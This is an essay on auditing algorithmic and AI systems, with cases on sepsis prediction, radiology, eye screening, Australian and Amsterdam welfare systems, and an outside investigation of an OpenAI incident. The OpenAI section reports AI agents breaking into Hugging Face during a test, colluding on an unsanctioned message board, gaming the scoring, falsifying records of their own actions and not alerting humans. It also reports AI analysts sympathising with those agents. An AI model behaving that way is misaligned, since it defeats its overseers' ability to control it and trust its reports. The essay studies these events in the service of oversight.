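An auditor who compares the time of the alert with the official time of onset will record a success, because the alert came 25 minutes earlier. But the doctor had already acted 40 minutes before the alert, so it gave no one advance warning.

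The last row could cause a worse mistake. If an auditor replays the record through the model in the order the readings were taken, the model will receive the low blood pressure at 14:45, although it couldn't have received that reading until 16:30 in actual use. The replayed model might then raise an alert before the doctor acted, and the auditor would report a success that never happened. Many record systems store both the time of a reading and the time someone entered it, but the auditor has to know that the difference matters and that nurses in this department use paper when it is busy.

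A second patient is recovering from surgery on a quiet ward. The alert appears at 02:00, the patient meets the criteria at 03:10, and nobody orders anything until 04:00, so the alert could have saved two hours. The model gets the same credit for both patients if the count is based only on official onset.

Even the official onset time for sepsis can be late by doctors' standards. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge* describes a survey in which 153 clinicians at three medical centres read accounts of eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the onset given by Sepsis-3, a widely used definition. Sepsis is easier to recognise when reading a case at a desk than on a ward, so the gap may be smaller in practice. But a model trained to predict that onset could predict it accurately and still alert doctors too late to help.

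### Epic's reply and the revised model

Epic disputed the 2021 results. According to Jercich, in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company said that the researchers had used a hypothetical set-up without the tuning a hospital should do first. Epic argued that a threshold of 6 would suit a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, while ward doctors and nurses would need a higher one. It also said that staff might otherwise have missed the 183 patients.

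Hospitals should choose their own thresholds, as Epic says, but a different threshold would not improve the AUC, which is calculated across all thresholds. A higher threshold also delays the alert. *Sepsis Prediction Model for Determining Sepsis vs SIRS, qSOFA, and SOFA* (Schertz, Lenoir and colleagues, 2023) found that with thresholds of 8 to 10, clinicians had typically acted 68 to 145 minutes before the score reached the threshold. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found that in two county emergency departments in Texas, the original model caught 14.7% of cases, with a median warning of zero minutes.

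An Epic spokesperson responded to the 2024 study by saying that hospitals using the model in different workflows had cut the odds of death from sepsis by 44% and given antibiotics about 40 minutes sooner, according to *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds* in Becker's Hospital Review.

The first claim rests on a comparison of one hospital system before and after it introduced the alert, using billing codes to identify patients with sepsis. This comparison can mislead if staff start to look harder for sepsis. Suppose a hospital finds 100 severe cases one year and 20 of the patients die. The next year it again finds 100 severe cases with 20 deaths, but it also finds 50 mild cases, all of whom recover. The death rate falls from 20% to 13%, although nobody's life was saved.

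The second claim is stronger, because it appears to come from a randomised trial in a Cleveland emergency department, where the alert went to pharmacists as well as doctors. A mediocre model can evidently help if its alert reaches someone with the time and authority to act. Auditors who don't know the workflow could therefore also judge a tool too harshly.

#### Results from 2026

In 2022 Epic released a second version, which it had trained on the Sepsis-3 definition and which hospitals can retrain on their own patients. Three groups published tests of it in 2026:

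- Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, studied four health systems that were already using it.
- Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran it silently at the Mass General Brigham hospitals in and around Boston, which means that it produced scores but staff didn't see them.
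- Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, studied silent scores at the three Tufts Medicine hospitals, which had not retrained it.

| Study | Patient visits or stays | AUC per visit or stay | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wong, Currey and colleagues | 227,091 | 0.82 to 0.92 | 13% to 26% |
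| Dutta and colleagues | 198,494 | 0.89 | 11% |
| Tuttle and colleagues | 31,951 | 0.86 | 14.5% |

The last column depends partly on the threshold each group chose. All the AUCs are well above the 2021 figure of 0.63, though some of the difference comes from a change of definition. Wong, Currey and colleagues compared the old and new versions on the same patients and found that the new one performed better at every site.

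Epic also seems to have fixed most of the leakage. When the four-system study counted only predictions made before staff showed any suspicion, the AUC fell by 0.01 to 0.03. Dutta and colleagues likewise report no significant decline. That slightly overstates their result, because their AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they stopped counting predictions at the first lactate order, and lactate was the most common first order in Kamran and colleagues' data.

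The remaining problems mostly concern how hospitals work and how researchers count cases. The model isn't reliable in a patient's first hour unless a blood count has come back, so Wong, Currey and colleagues left out patients who developed sepsis before the model became reliable. This removed 9.8% of sepsis cases at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta but 30.1% at Michigan. The model could therefore be much less useful at a hospital with a slow laboratory than its AUC suggests. The threshold needed to detect 60% of cases also varied, from 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory, so one hospital can't safely copy another's.

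The choice of sepsis definition also changes the result. In the Boston data, 5,832 visits counted as sepsis under Sepsis-3, but only 2,366 did under the definition used for Medicare's hospital quality reports. The AUC was 0.89 under Sepsis-3, 0.94 under the Medicare definition, and 0.85 under a third definition that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses for surveillance.

A model in live use can also affect the case labels that researchers later use to score it. An alert may prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and those orders are part of how Sepsis-3 identifies a case. The four-system study found no change in the recorded rate of sepsis after the new version was introduced, which suggests that the effect was small. Silent testing avoids this effect but can't measure how staff respond to alerts.

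Tuttle and colleagues raise the more basic objection that most studies judge a whole stay by its highest score, while staff see alerts one at a time. When the Tufts researchers assessed the predictions hour by hour, asking whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.62 and false alerts rose from 6 to 24 for each true one. The per-stay method makes the model look better partly because patients without sepsis go home sooner, after a median of 4.7 hours compared with 6.8 days, and so have less time to set off a false alarm. Dutta and colleagues still got an AUC of 0.84 with a similar eight-hour window, so retraining on local patients may help a good deal.

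The researchers also differ on how to handle false alerts. Wong, Currey and colleagues recommend silencing repeat alerts, for instance for eight hours. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated this, the AUC dropped to 0.53, because an early false alarm could silence a later correct alert. A hospital's mute setting can apparently do as much damage as a bad model, and an auditor who tests only the model won't detect it.

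None of the three studies measured whether patients live longer with the new version.

### Labels in radiology

The sepsis researchers could argue about definitions, but they had test results and later events. In radiology, the "right answer" is often just another radiologist's opinion. Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf (2021), in *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?*, spent 11 months in 2019 watching a large American hospital decide whether to adopt five AI tools. They attended 31 meetings and followed 23 managers, most of them also practising radiologists.

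As most auditors would, the managers first compared the published AUCs, which were as high as 0.989 for a tool that estimates a child's bone age from a hand X-ray, and checked the qualifications of the experts who supplied the ground truth (the recorded answers used to score each tool). Both checks satisfied them, but all five tools disappointed them when tried on the hospital's own images. A tool that outlines brain tumours "takes half the scalp with it," one manager said.

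To find the reason, the managers asked how the experts had produced the labels. The developers of a tool that reads mammograms had shown radiologists only the current image, to make the comparison with the AI fair. In practice, radiologists always look at the patient's earlier images too, and the profession considers it malpractice not to. Lebovitz and colleagues describe the problem as a difference between know-what, the conclusion an expert records, and know-how, the way an expert reaches and checks it. The labels contained only know-what. This resembles the gap between a procedure and work as done, except that here the missing work was absent from the data as well as from the manual.

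The hospital's own trial had the same weakness, because its radiologists had written the new labels. When the managers put one tumour outline on a screen, they disagreed about where the edges should be, and the field's several standards gave different answers. A manager assessing the bone-age tool said, "I have no idea how good we [experts] are."

Poor labels can reverse the ranking of two tools. Suppose an expert labels 100 images and gets 85 right. A perfect tool will agree with only 85 of the labels, while a tool that has learned to copy the expert's mistakes could agree with all 100. In *The Illusion of Human AI Parity Under Uncertainty*, Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026) write that comparisons of the abilities of current AI systems, including large language models, typically ignore uncertainty in the experts' answers. An auditor could measure some of this uncertainty by having several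 experts label the same images separately, and could sometimes use a biopsy or the patient's later history instead of expert opinion. These alternatives cost more and can take a year or longer.

The hospital took three of the five tools further, for reasons other than accuracy. One tool moved urgent chest X-rays to the front of the queue. A radiologist would still read every image, so a false alarm would do little harm. The managers also kept the tumour tool, because they considered their existing method of measuring tumours even worse. They were unsure about the two breast cancer tools. One of these took extra time because a radiologist had to draw boxes around each lesion in two views. An outsider who had the same accuracy figures but didn't know the department would have had trouble predicting any of these decisions.

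The study covered only one hospital, and the tools are now old. The managers also had a reason to stress what the tools lacked, because the tools might take over some of their work. But they had been keen on the tools at first and began to doubt them after seeing poor results.

### Eye screening in Thai clinics

Diabetes can damage the retina and eventually cause blindness, so people with diabetes need regular eye checks. In Thailand, nurses photographed patients' eyes and emailed the pictures to a specialist, who usually took one or two weeks to reply. Google developed a system that could assess a photograph almost at once. In an early test on photographs from Thailand's national screening programme, the system was about as accurate as specialists. All 25,326 photographs in the test were good enough to grade.

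For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at eleven Thai clinics that used the system. The nurses photographed dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of the images as too poor to assess. It referred those patients to a specialist at another clinic on another day, even when the nurse could see no sign of disease in the picture. That could mean a day without pay and a long journey. Some nurses therefore discouraged patients from joining the study, so travel also affected who was in the data.

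Slow internet connections caused further delays, because the system had to upload each image. One nurse said that patients had been waiting since 6 a.m. and that the clinic had screened only ten of them in its first two hours.

Rejecting a blurred photograph is sensible, since a patient wrongly given the "all clear" could lose their sight. But accuracy figures that leave out rejected images describe only part of the service. Suppose the system rejects the images of 21 out of 100 patients and is right about 95% of the others. Only about 75 of the 100 would get a correct answer.

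Image quality also depends on who takes the photograph. MDedge reports that in one comparison, 42.5% of retinal photographs were ungradable in primary care, where medical assistants took them, compared with 14.5% in specialist clinics, which had a trained photographer. A day's training or a darker room might help a clinic more than a better model would.

The evidence on Google's system has improved since 2020. A later study in Thai community screening found it 94.7% accurate, compared with 93.5% for retina specialists. *Artificial Intelligence Deployment Diabetic Retinopathy*, a commentary on that study, accepts that the system is robust but says its effect on care is still uncertain, including whether instant results make patients more likely to attend their referrals.

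The clinic study is also a counterexample to the usual worry that insiders won't disclose problems, because several of the researchers, including Beede, worked for Google. They could watch nurses at work, and the company let them publish what they saw. An outside auditor who had the same images but no reason to visit the clinics would probably have reported the accuracy and perhaps the rejection rate, but not the journeys patients had to make.

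### Central laboratories or local testing

In December 2023, Nigam Shah of Stanford University and colleagues, including officials from two federal health agencies, published a proposal in the medical journal *JAMA* for a national network of "assurance laboratories". Each laboratory would test AI tools on data from many hospitals and share the results. A vendor would face one set of tests instead of hundreds, and a hospital without data scientists could read those results.

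In a *Nature Medicine* commentary the same year, Alexey Youssef and colleagues argued for the opposite emphasis. They wanted hospitals to validate each tool on their own patients, before use and repeatedly afterwards, instead of relying on tests done elsewhere. Shah co-wrote this paper too, so the two camps are closer than they sometimes appear in the debate.

The sepsis results support local testing. Even if a central laboratory had reported that Epic's new version has an AUC of about 0.87, every hospital in the four-system study would still have needed to find its own threshold. The laboratory couldn't have known how quickly each hospital processes a blood count or how long it mutes alerts. All three 2026 studies found that results depended on local conditions or analytical choices, and Wong, Currey and colleagues tell hospitals to run their own validation.

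But local testing is expensive. Duke University researchers estimated in 2017 that putting one kidney disease model into use had cost about $220,000, and a hospital may run dozens of models. In a 2023 national survey, about 61% of hospitals that used predictive models had checked them for accuracy on their own patients, and 44% had checked them for bias. Hospitals with more money and technical staff were more likely to do so.

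Small hospitals also have too few sepsis cases to evaluate a model quickly, however much they spend. The Boston study included two critical access hospitals, which are small and mostly rural. Together they had 11,215 patient visits in five and a half months, of which 19 counted as sepsis under the Medicare-based definition, or about ten per hospital. If a model caught six of ten cases, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 88%. A hospital that size would need years to measure the rate usefully, and Epic might release another version before then.

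Small hospitals could pool their data or borrow analysts from a larger partner, as the two in the Boston study effectively did. They could also divide the work with a central laboratory, which would handle the checks that need data from many patients, such as measuring accuracy, looking for leakage and comparing demographic groups. Each hospital would handle those that require a visit, such as finding out who receives the alerts and how promptly staff enter readings. Walking through a few patients' care costs little and doesn't need a large sample.

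The laboratories have also met political opposition over their independence. Their main promoter was the Coalition for Health AI, whose members include Mayo Clinic, Duke, Stanford, Microsoft and Google. In 2024, Republican members of Congress objected that large hospitals and technology companies would be judging products that compete with their own. The coalition drafted rules that would require laboratories to disclose their ties to developers, but disclosure doesn't remove a conflict of interest. The Trump administration's health officials distanced themselves from the coalition in 2025. That September, the coalition and the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, issued voluntary guidance that leaves much of the testing and monitoring to each hospital.

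Neither plan has become a national requirement. The three sepsis studies of 2026 came from health systems with researchers on staff, and hospitals without researchers still depend largely on the vendor's figures or on results from elsewhere. Published results also don't always change what hospitals use. In August 2025, four years after the Michigan test, more than 100 health care organisations were still running the original sepsis model.

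## Outside reviews of two welfare systems and of an incident at OpenAI

Unlike a hospital checking a sepsis alert, a welfare office that stops someone's payment seldom finds out whether it was right, because its records show the penalty but not whether the person deserved it. An AI developer investigating its own agents, by contrast, may have a nearly complete record of what they did, but the record is far too long for anyone to read in full.

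Outsiders have recently examined systems of both kinds. Deloitte reviewed the software behind Australia's welfare penalties, journalists reconstructed Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair model for screening welfare applications, and three researchers investigated OpenAI agents that had broken into another company. All of them had better access than most auditors get, but in most cases someone else decided what they could ask.

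### Australia's automated welfare penalties

Since 2018, Australia has used the Targeted Compliance Framework to penalise unemployed people who miss appointments, don't look for work or fail to meet other conditions of their benefits. In late 2024 about 641,000 people a month were subject to these conditions. Employment service providers, which deal with job seekers, report a missed obligation, and the computer can then suspend a payment or add a demerit point. After five demerits in six months, a person who fails again can lose one week's payment, then two weeks', and then the benefit itself. The software follows fixed rules and doesn't learn from data, but it raises the same questions for an auditor as an AI tool would.

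The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired Deloitte to review the system in December 2024, after finding that it had wrongly penalised some people. The contract was worth A$440,000, according to Particle.news' *Deloitte to Repay Final Installment After Errors in A$440,000 Welfare Report*. The department agreed the questions and gave Deloitte the code, design documents, internal policies and interviews with technical, policy and assurance staff.

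#### What Deloitte found

Deloitte's *Targeted Compliance Framework Statement of Assurance* (2025) concludes that the firm could give no assurance about the system's decisions, the business rules behind them, or the department's supervision of the system. Staff had kept patching the software instead of planning changes, partly because it had no dedicated maintenance budget. It now contained thousands of lines of duplicate or conflicting code, so any new change risked breaking something else.

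The department had already acknowledged three "IT defects", which had harmed at least 1,326 people. Deloitte found that two of them came from translating policy into rules badly, not from programming errors. The code did what its designers had intended in 2018, so an auditor who had only checked it against its specification would have passed it. One of the two problems went unnoticed for five years and affected 1,165 people. Deloitte said that discovering the cause of these defects made it more confident in the software's stability but less confident in the software's decisions.

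The remaining incident began when technical staff tried to fix the oldest problem and introduced a new one that led to wrongful penalties for another 73 people.

Deloitte also compared the system with the law. Before imposing some penalties, an official must decide whether a person's failure was intentional or persistent, or whether they had a reasonable excuse. Deloitte found no evidence that the software had ever included a step for using this discretion. In September 2024 the department paused one type of cancellation, but errors in its own processes then led to 45 more cancellations.

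Deloitte prepared the Statement of Assurance as advice, outside Australia's auditing standards, so despite its title it isn't an assurance opinion in the accountants' sense. Deloitte accepted no duty of care to anyone but the government, gave no legal opinion, and didn't assess whether individual penalties were lawful. A job seeker who had lost a payment could learn from the review that the system was unreliable, but not whether the department owed them money.

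#### The invented references

In August 2025 the *Australian Financial Review* asked Deloitte about four academic sources cited in its Final Report, the longer companion to the Statement. The sources included two books attributed to the same legal scholar. According to *Deloitte to Repay Final Instalment Over AI Errors*, Christopher Rudge of the University of Sydney had identified more than a dozen references that didn't exist. The report also contained an invented quotation from a Federal Court judgment.

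In a letter to the Department of Finance that September, Deloitte (2025) described two uses of AI. The first was to help analyse the system's code, with a tool based on ChatGPT that the employment department had consented to and hosted on its own cloud service. The second came at the end of the project, when Deloitte's staff used ChatGPT and an in-house chatbot to shorten a summary of a court case and to complete and format the citations. They checked the results and corrected some errors, but missed others.

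The first published version of the report disclosed none of this. Region reports that the department posted a corrected version on 3 October. That version removed the false references and disclosed the code-analysis tool in its methodology. Deloitte agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee. In its apology to the head of the department on 14 October, Deloitte (2025) admitted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". The department replaced the report again in February 2026 to make further corrections, according to DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025).

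An academic quoted in *Deloitte AI report* (2025) argued that nobody could trust the recommendations any longer, because an AI had done "the core analysis". The department replied that the substance of the review still stood.

The department seems to be mostly right, though it had an obvious interest in saying so. A false reference to a law book doesn't change what the software did to 1,326 people, and the department had identified those cases before Deloitte's review. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* separately found that the government had unlawfully cancelled payments under one section of the law.

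The academic's objection is stronger against Deloitte's description of the code, because outsiders can't inspect the code or repeat the analysis and so have to trust the firm and its tool. The AI tool could have misread the code too. Nobody has shown that it did, but Deloitte's assurance that staff reviewed the tool's output is less comforting given that the firm failed to catch the invented books.

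The corrected September version of the Statement still contains a smaller mistake. It reports 194,670 payment suspensions over three months as an average of 48,667 a month, which is the total divided by four instead of three. The correct average is 64,890. This mistake doesn't affect any of the conclusions either, but a reader could have found it by checking the arithmetic.

Finding the false references took more knowledge, because someone had to know the literature on welfare law well enough to notice that the cited books were not in it. An editor who checked only that each claim had a correctly formatted footnote would have found nothing wrong.

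#### The people Deloitte doesn't list

The Statement's list of interviews names the department's staff, and elsewhere the Statement mentions subject matter experts. It doesn't list job seekers or the providers' staff who report them. Yet it cites an estimate by the Australian Council of Social Service (ACOSS), a welfare advocacy body, that more than 85% of penalties and demerits began with services led by providers. The Ombudsman later investigated providers' decisions and found that the department supervised them poorly.

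An auditor could have sat with a provider's caseworker for a morning to find out what the caseworker records when someone rings to say that the bus is late, and whether two caseworkers in the same office treat that call alike. An auditor can't learn either from the code, because the code receives only the report that the caseworker decides to make.

Others suspected that the system was breaking the law before Deloitte did. Departmental staff briefed the Ombudsman about possibly unlawful cancellations on 27 November 2024, and ACOSS raised concerns on 6 December, more than two weeks before Deloitte's appointment. ACOSS's *Remove payment suspensions now after damning Deloitte report* says the review "confirms what we already knew". That slightly undersells the review, because ACOSS knew that the system was harming people but couldn't have known that the software was working as designed when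 it did so.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried to find such problems before it used its system. Dutch officials had good reason to be careful because the national tax authority had wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud and had treated foreign nationality as a sign of risk. The city's machine-learning model, Smart Check, scored new welfare applications and flagged those that an investigator should examine. The city had it use 15 characteristics, such as an applicant's assets and earlier benefit claims, and deliberately excluded nationality, gender and age.

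MIT Technology Review, the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw* reported on the project in 2025. The city had given the journalists several versions of the model, along with data on how it had scored real applicants. The journalists were the closest the project had to independent auditors, but they became involved after it had ended.

The city commissioned and paid for the model and ran most of the tests. It also used outside consultants, including Paul de Koning, who helped manage the model's deployment and so couldn't have audited it independently. According to the journalists, the city spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 on a contract with Deloitte. With such a small contract, Deloitte can hardly deserve most of the credit or blame for the result. We can therefore learn little from this case about consultants who don't know the work, although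 it is good evidence about the limits of testing before launch.

#### Fair in the tests, unfair in the pilot

The city's main test of fairness compared how often the model wrongly flagged people in different groups. The first version was more likely to wrongly flag applicants who weren't Dutch or who had a migration background. The developers then reweighted the training data, so that some past cases counted more than others when the model learned. In further tests, the difference largely disappeared.

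The Participation Council, a 15-member advisory body that includes welfare recipients and their advocates, still opposed the project. Its members feared discrimination and objected to a system that would treat people as suspects when they asked for help. Equalising the error rates across groups couldn't resolve the second objection, because the model would still wrongly flag some people. The council could only advise, and the city went ahead with a live pilot in 2023.

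During the pilot, the model scored about 1,600 applications over roughly three months. The bias reappeared in the other direction, with the model now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals, and women. It also flagged more people than caseworkers did and was no better at identifying those who needed investigation. The city ended the experiment that November.

A difference between the training data and the pilot could explain the reversal. The model had learned from about 3,400 past investigations of people the city had already chosen to investigate, while the pilot covered people who had simply applied. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model wrongly flags 40% of honest people who have recently moved house and no honest people who haven't. In the old files, half of the honest Dutch people and half of the honest non-Dutch people had recently moved, so the model wrongly flagged 20%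 of each group and passed its fairness test. Among new applicants, 60% of the honest Dutch people have recently moved, but only 30% of the honest non-Dutch people have. The model now wrongly flags 24% of honest Dutch applicants and 12% of honest non-Dutch applicants.

Chance may also have contributed, because a short pilot has few people in each group. If the invented example had only 50 honest applicants per group, a difference that large would arise about one time in eight even with an even-handed model.

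An outside auditor who reran the city's tests on the old files would have confirmed that reweighting worked. To predict the reversal, the auditor would have needed to ask how those files came to exist and whether new applicants resembled the people in them. Investigators and caseworkers could have helped answer those questions. The pilot was worthwhile because even they might not have predicted which way the bias would shift.

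Amsterdam spent half a million euros and got no usable tool, but it discovered the problem in months, while the oldest design flaw in Australia's system lasted five years. The council could reasonably reply that the city might have saved the money by listening to it.

### Three researchers at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test run by OpenAI. Goyal and colleagues point out that SB 53, California's law on frontier models, did not require OpenAI to report the incident, because the law defines reportable incidents narrowly. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that the company engaged the security firm CrowdStrike to check its main findings. It also says that OpenAI worked with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, on an outside assessment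 of how the agents had behaved.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe that assessment and its terms in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They took no payment, in line with METR's policy, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models, which they valued at about $400,000.

The two sides agreed on seven questions. Six resembled questions that METR had already proposed for such investigations, and covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they collaborated and whether they hid their actions. OpenAI asked for the seventh, which was whether the test itself had encouraged the bad behaviour. This was a fair question, but also the one most likely to shift some of the blame elsewhere. The answer was largely yes, because perhaps 30% to 40%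 of the programs in the test were impossible to attack in the permitted way, which drove agents to look for ways to cheat.

The agreement excluded the questions a regulator would probably ask first. The researchers couldn't investigate whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, how training had produced the behaviour, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. They also couldn't examine OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation, its plans to fix the problem, or anything that happened after 13 July, although the agents later compromised more of OpenAI's own systems.

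#### What they found

About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. Around 700 joined the attack. They seem to have been trying more to learn how the test was scored than to steal the answers. Many recognised that the attack lay outside their task, and some had ethical doubts, but this rarely changed what they did. No agent warned a human, and a search of the transcripts found only three to six that had considered it.

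The agents also worked together on ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and partly succeeded. Wijk and colleagues found false entries in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. All of them were small, obvious experiments, but the researchers couldn't rule out subtler ones. Financial auditors face a similar risk when a client's staff could alter the books.

#### How a sample revealed the missing records

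OpenAI's staff chose the first transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in. The investigators had no direct access to the company's data, so they couldn't tell from the transcripts alone how many relevant ones the search had missed. To check, they drew 100 random messages from the board, of which 15 concerned the attack, and tried to match those 15 to the agents in the transcripts. They found the writers of only three. A later search by OpenAI found the writers of six, but either result meant that most of the activity was missing.

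| Visit | Transcripts available | Estimated coverage of agents' activity |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | about 80, later about 285 | not yet measured |
| 5–6 August | about 285 | roughly 30%, by OpenAI's estimate |
| 15–16 August | about 1,300 | a bit over 90% |

OpenAI had planned only the first visit, but it invited the researchers back twice and eventually gave them the larger set of transcripts. The researchers learned only on the third visit that agents had successfully falsified some records. If they had based their report on the original two days, they would have missed this and might have mistaken an incomplete set of transcripts for a complete one.

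The test could work in other audits. An auditor of the invented claims office could pick refused claims at random from customers' letters and look for them in the log of flags. If many were missing, the auditor would know that the log was incomplete, even without knowing why.

The researchers also questioned nine OpenAI staff about the agents and about how the company had assembled the data. These were questions about workflow, in this case that of a research laboratory where most of the workers were software. The researchers could not have learned how OpenAI's staff had chosen the transcripts just by knowing how language models generally behave.

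#### What they couldn't check

Wijk and colleagues couldn't query the main model, which accounted for about 95% of the agents involved. OpenAI had cut off access to it after the incident and said that its own researchers couldn't use it either. The outside researchers could therefore read what the agents had written but couldn't run follow-up experiments, such as giving the model the same test without the impossible tasks.

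The researchers also couldn't read everything themselves, because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (fragments of words). They relied on AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had also run about 5% of the agents in the incident. These AI analysts overlooked a large amount of data in one draft chart and invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to accept the point of view of the agents they were reading about, and one did not say explicitly that an agent's behaviour had been malicious and deceptive. Ghanem and Al-Bander's warning about auditors that share a model with the client applies here, though the problem included sympathy for the agents as well as shared blind spots. The researchers acknowledged that they might not have noticed if their analysts had lied.

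Using AI was still reasonable, since three people couldn't have read the transcripts in six days or even six months. The better remedy would have been to add a second set of AI analysts built on another company's model and have humans examine the cases where the two sets disagreed.

#### How independent was it?

OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the published review, except a general account of its scope and terms. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, compared with more than 100 in the private version. The researchers marked many of the cuts and stated at the front that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. This is a useful safeguard, because readers at least know that the researchers would have said so if it had.

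METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and the researchers knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again. They admit in a footnote that this affected judgement calls in the drafting, editing and redaction, although they stand by their conclusions.

On the forum LessWrong, where a version of the report was posted as *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, one reader commented that it "cannot be called an independent report in any sense". Another replied that OpenAI had at least let the researchers return when their first access proved too narrow.

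The first reader goes too far. The review contains plenty that is embarrassing to OpenAI, and it was more revealing than the company's own account, which *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem* criticizes for quoting essentially none of the models' reasoning. But the reader is right that OpenAI held the power. It decided whether there would be an investigation, what it would cover and whether the researchers could come back. Refusing a fee removed one reason for METR to be lenient, but METR still needed OpenAI to invite it back.

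METR wants such investigations to become routine. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR proposes that companies log all incidents of this kind and have the most serious ones investigated in depth, ideally by independent researchers. The investigations would also cover how training produced the behaviour, which the agreement with OpenAI excluded.

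### Four levels of assurance

Readers of these reviews need to know how much each one could have missed. *Frontier AI Auditing*, which Miles Brundage and colleagues published in January 2026, proposes four AI Assurance Levels for this purpose, which describe how deeply an auditor examined a leading developer and how much the auditor had to take on trust.

| Level | What the auditor can do | Status |
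|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Assess mainly a particular system, relying heavily on information from the company | The best of current practice, and the proposed baseline |
| AAL-2 | See more private information, interview staff and assess risks across the company | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Take less on trust and examine a wider range of systems and processes | Not yet feasible |
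| AAL-4 | Rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

A label like this would help because "independent investigation" could describe a week's visit or a year's, and readers tend to assume the longer one. METR's six days were much shorter than the months that AAL-2 requires, although the researchers saw some unusually private material.

The proposal would also attach conditions to each finding and withdraw it once the conditions no longer hold. Amsterdam's fairness test could have carried the condition that new applicants resemble the people in the old files. The result would then have expired on the first day of the pilot, when the city began to score a different population. This is better than dating the report, because a finding can become false overnight or stay true for years.

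Brundage and colleagues would let companies correct factual errors in an audit but not influence its conclusions. They also want a body that checks the auditors, modelled on the American board that inspects accounting firms. Some of the group work for organisations that assess or insure AI systems, including METR, so they could benefit from greater demand for audits. The levels may still be a good idea, but this conflict of interest is a reason to have someone else decide which audits earn them.

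The levels measure access to a developer and trust in its statements, but not what an auditor knows about the places where people use the product. This limitation matters more outside the laboratories. Deloitte had about six months, the source code and interviews with staff, so its review of the Australian system would look fairly deep on such a scale, whether or not anyone had spoken to a job seeker. A similar scale for audits of deployers could measure whether the auditor watched the work, spoke to people without a manager present and traced some decisions through to the person affected.

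### Auditors who move in

Auditors can learn a company's work by becoming embedded evaluators, who work inside the company for long periods with access close to that of its employees. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have committed to such arrangements. An embedded evaluator could have told METR's researchers at the start that 285 transcripts were too few.

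Bodkin and colleagues propose that these auditors test whether teams understand their own work. They worry that the people who approve new code at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google no longer understand it, now that AI writes at least three quarters of it. In a comprehension audit, the auditor picks a piece of research or software and questions the team responsible, much as examiners question a student about a thesis. Team members have to explain how it works, why they built it that way and how it can fail. They can use AI to find and display their work but not to answer for them. Someone on the team must understand each important part, though nobody has to explain inner workings of a neural network that are obscure to the whole field.

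If the team fails, it can't release anything that depends on the work until it has filled the gap in its knowledge. Repeated failures lead to wider restrictions.

Auditors wouldn't need to examine everything. If a fraction *p* of projects would fail, the chance that *n* randomly chosen audits include at least one failure is:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If the failure rate is 25%, 17 audits give a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If it is 5%, 17 audits give only a 58% chance, and auditors would need 90 to reach 99%. The formula assumes that failures are independent and that an auditor recognises one when it occurs. The second assumption is doubtful for an auditor who doesn't understand the project, because a confident wrong answer can sound much like a right one.

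For this reason, Bodkin and colleagues want external auditors to have the technical knowledge of subject experts and to be onboarded like new technical staff, with access to training materials, source code and internal documents. This implies a long engagement. Auditors may use AI to prepare, but must understand enough to ask the questions and justify the grades themselves. METR's team couldn't have met that standard in six days, when its AI analysts alone produced more than a thousand pages.

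The evidence for these audits is still indirect. Bodkin and colleagues found that human reviewers of leading open-source AI projects made fewer comments per line as the volume of code grew. This suggests people are checking less carefully, but it doesn't show that an oral examination would restore their understanding. Staff could also learn to prepare for the examination, although teams would get little notice under the proposal, which is meant to prevent this.

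The idea could also be useful outside AI laboratories. Deloitte found that Australia's department had no reliable way to trace the system's rules to the law. An auditor could have asked officials to choose one automatic suspension and explain which legal test it met and who had applied that test. If nobody could answer, the auditor would have had a serious finding before reading any code.

#### The price of closeness

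The worry about long-serving financial auditors also applies to embedded evaluators. It is harder to fail a team after working beside it for months, and an evaluator who sees a team approve unread code every day may come to see this as normal, even without wanting to please anyone.

METR's footnote shows that its researchers were cautious because they were thinking about future access. They had spent only six days at OpenAI, so familiarity can't explain much of their caution. Embedding auditors in a company would make them even more dependent on it for access if the company could end the arrangement whenever it disliked a finding.

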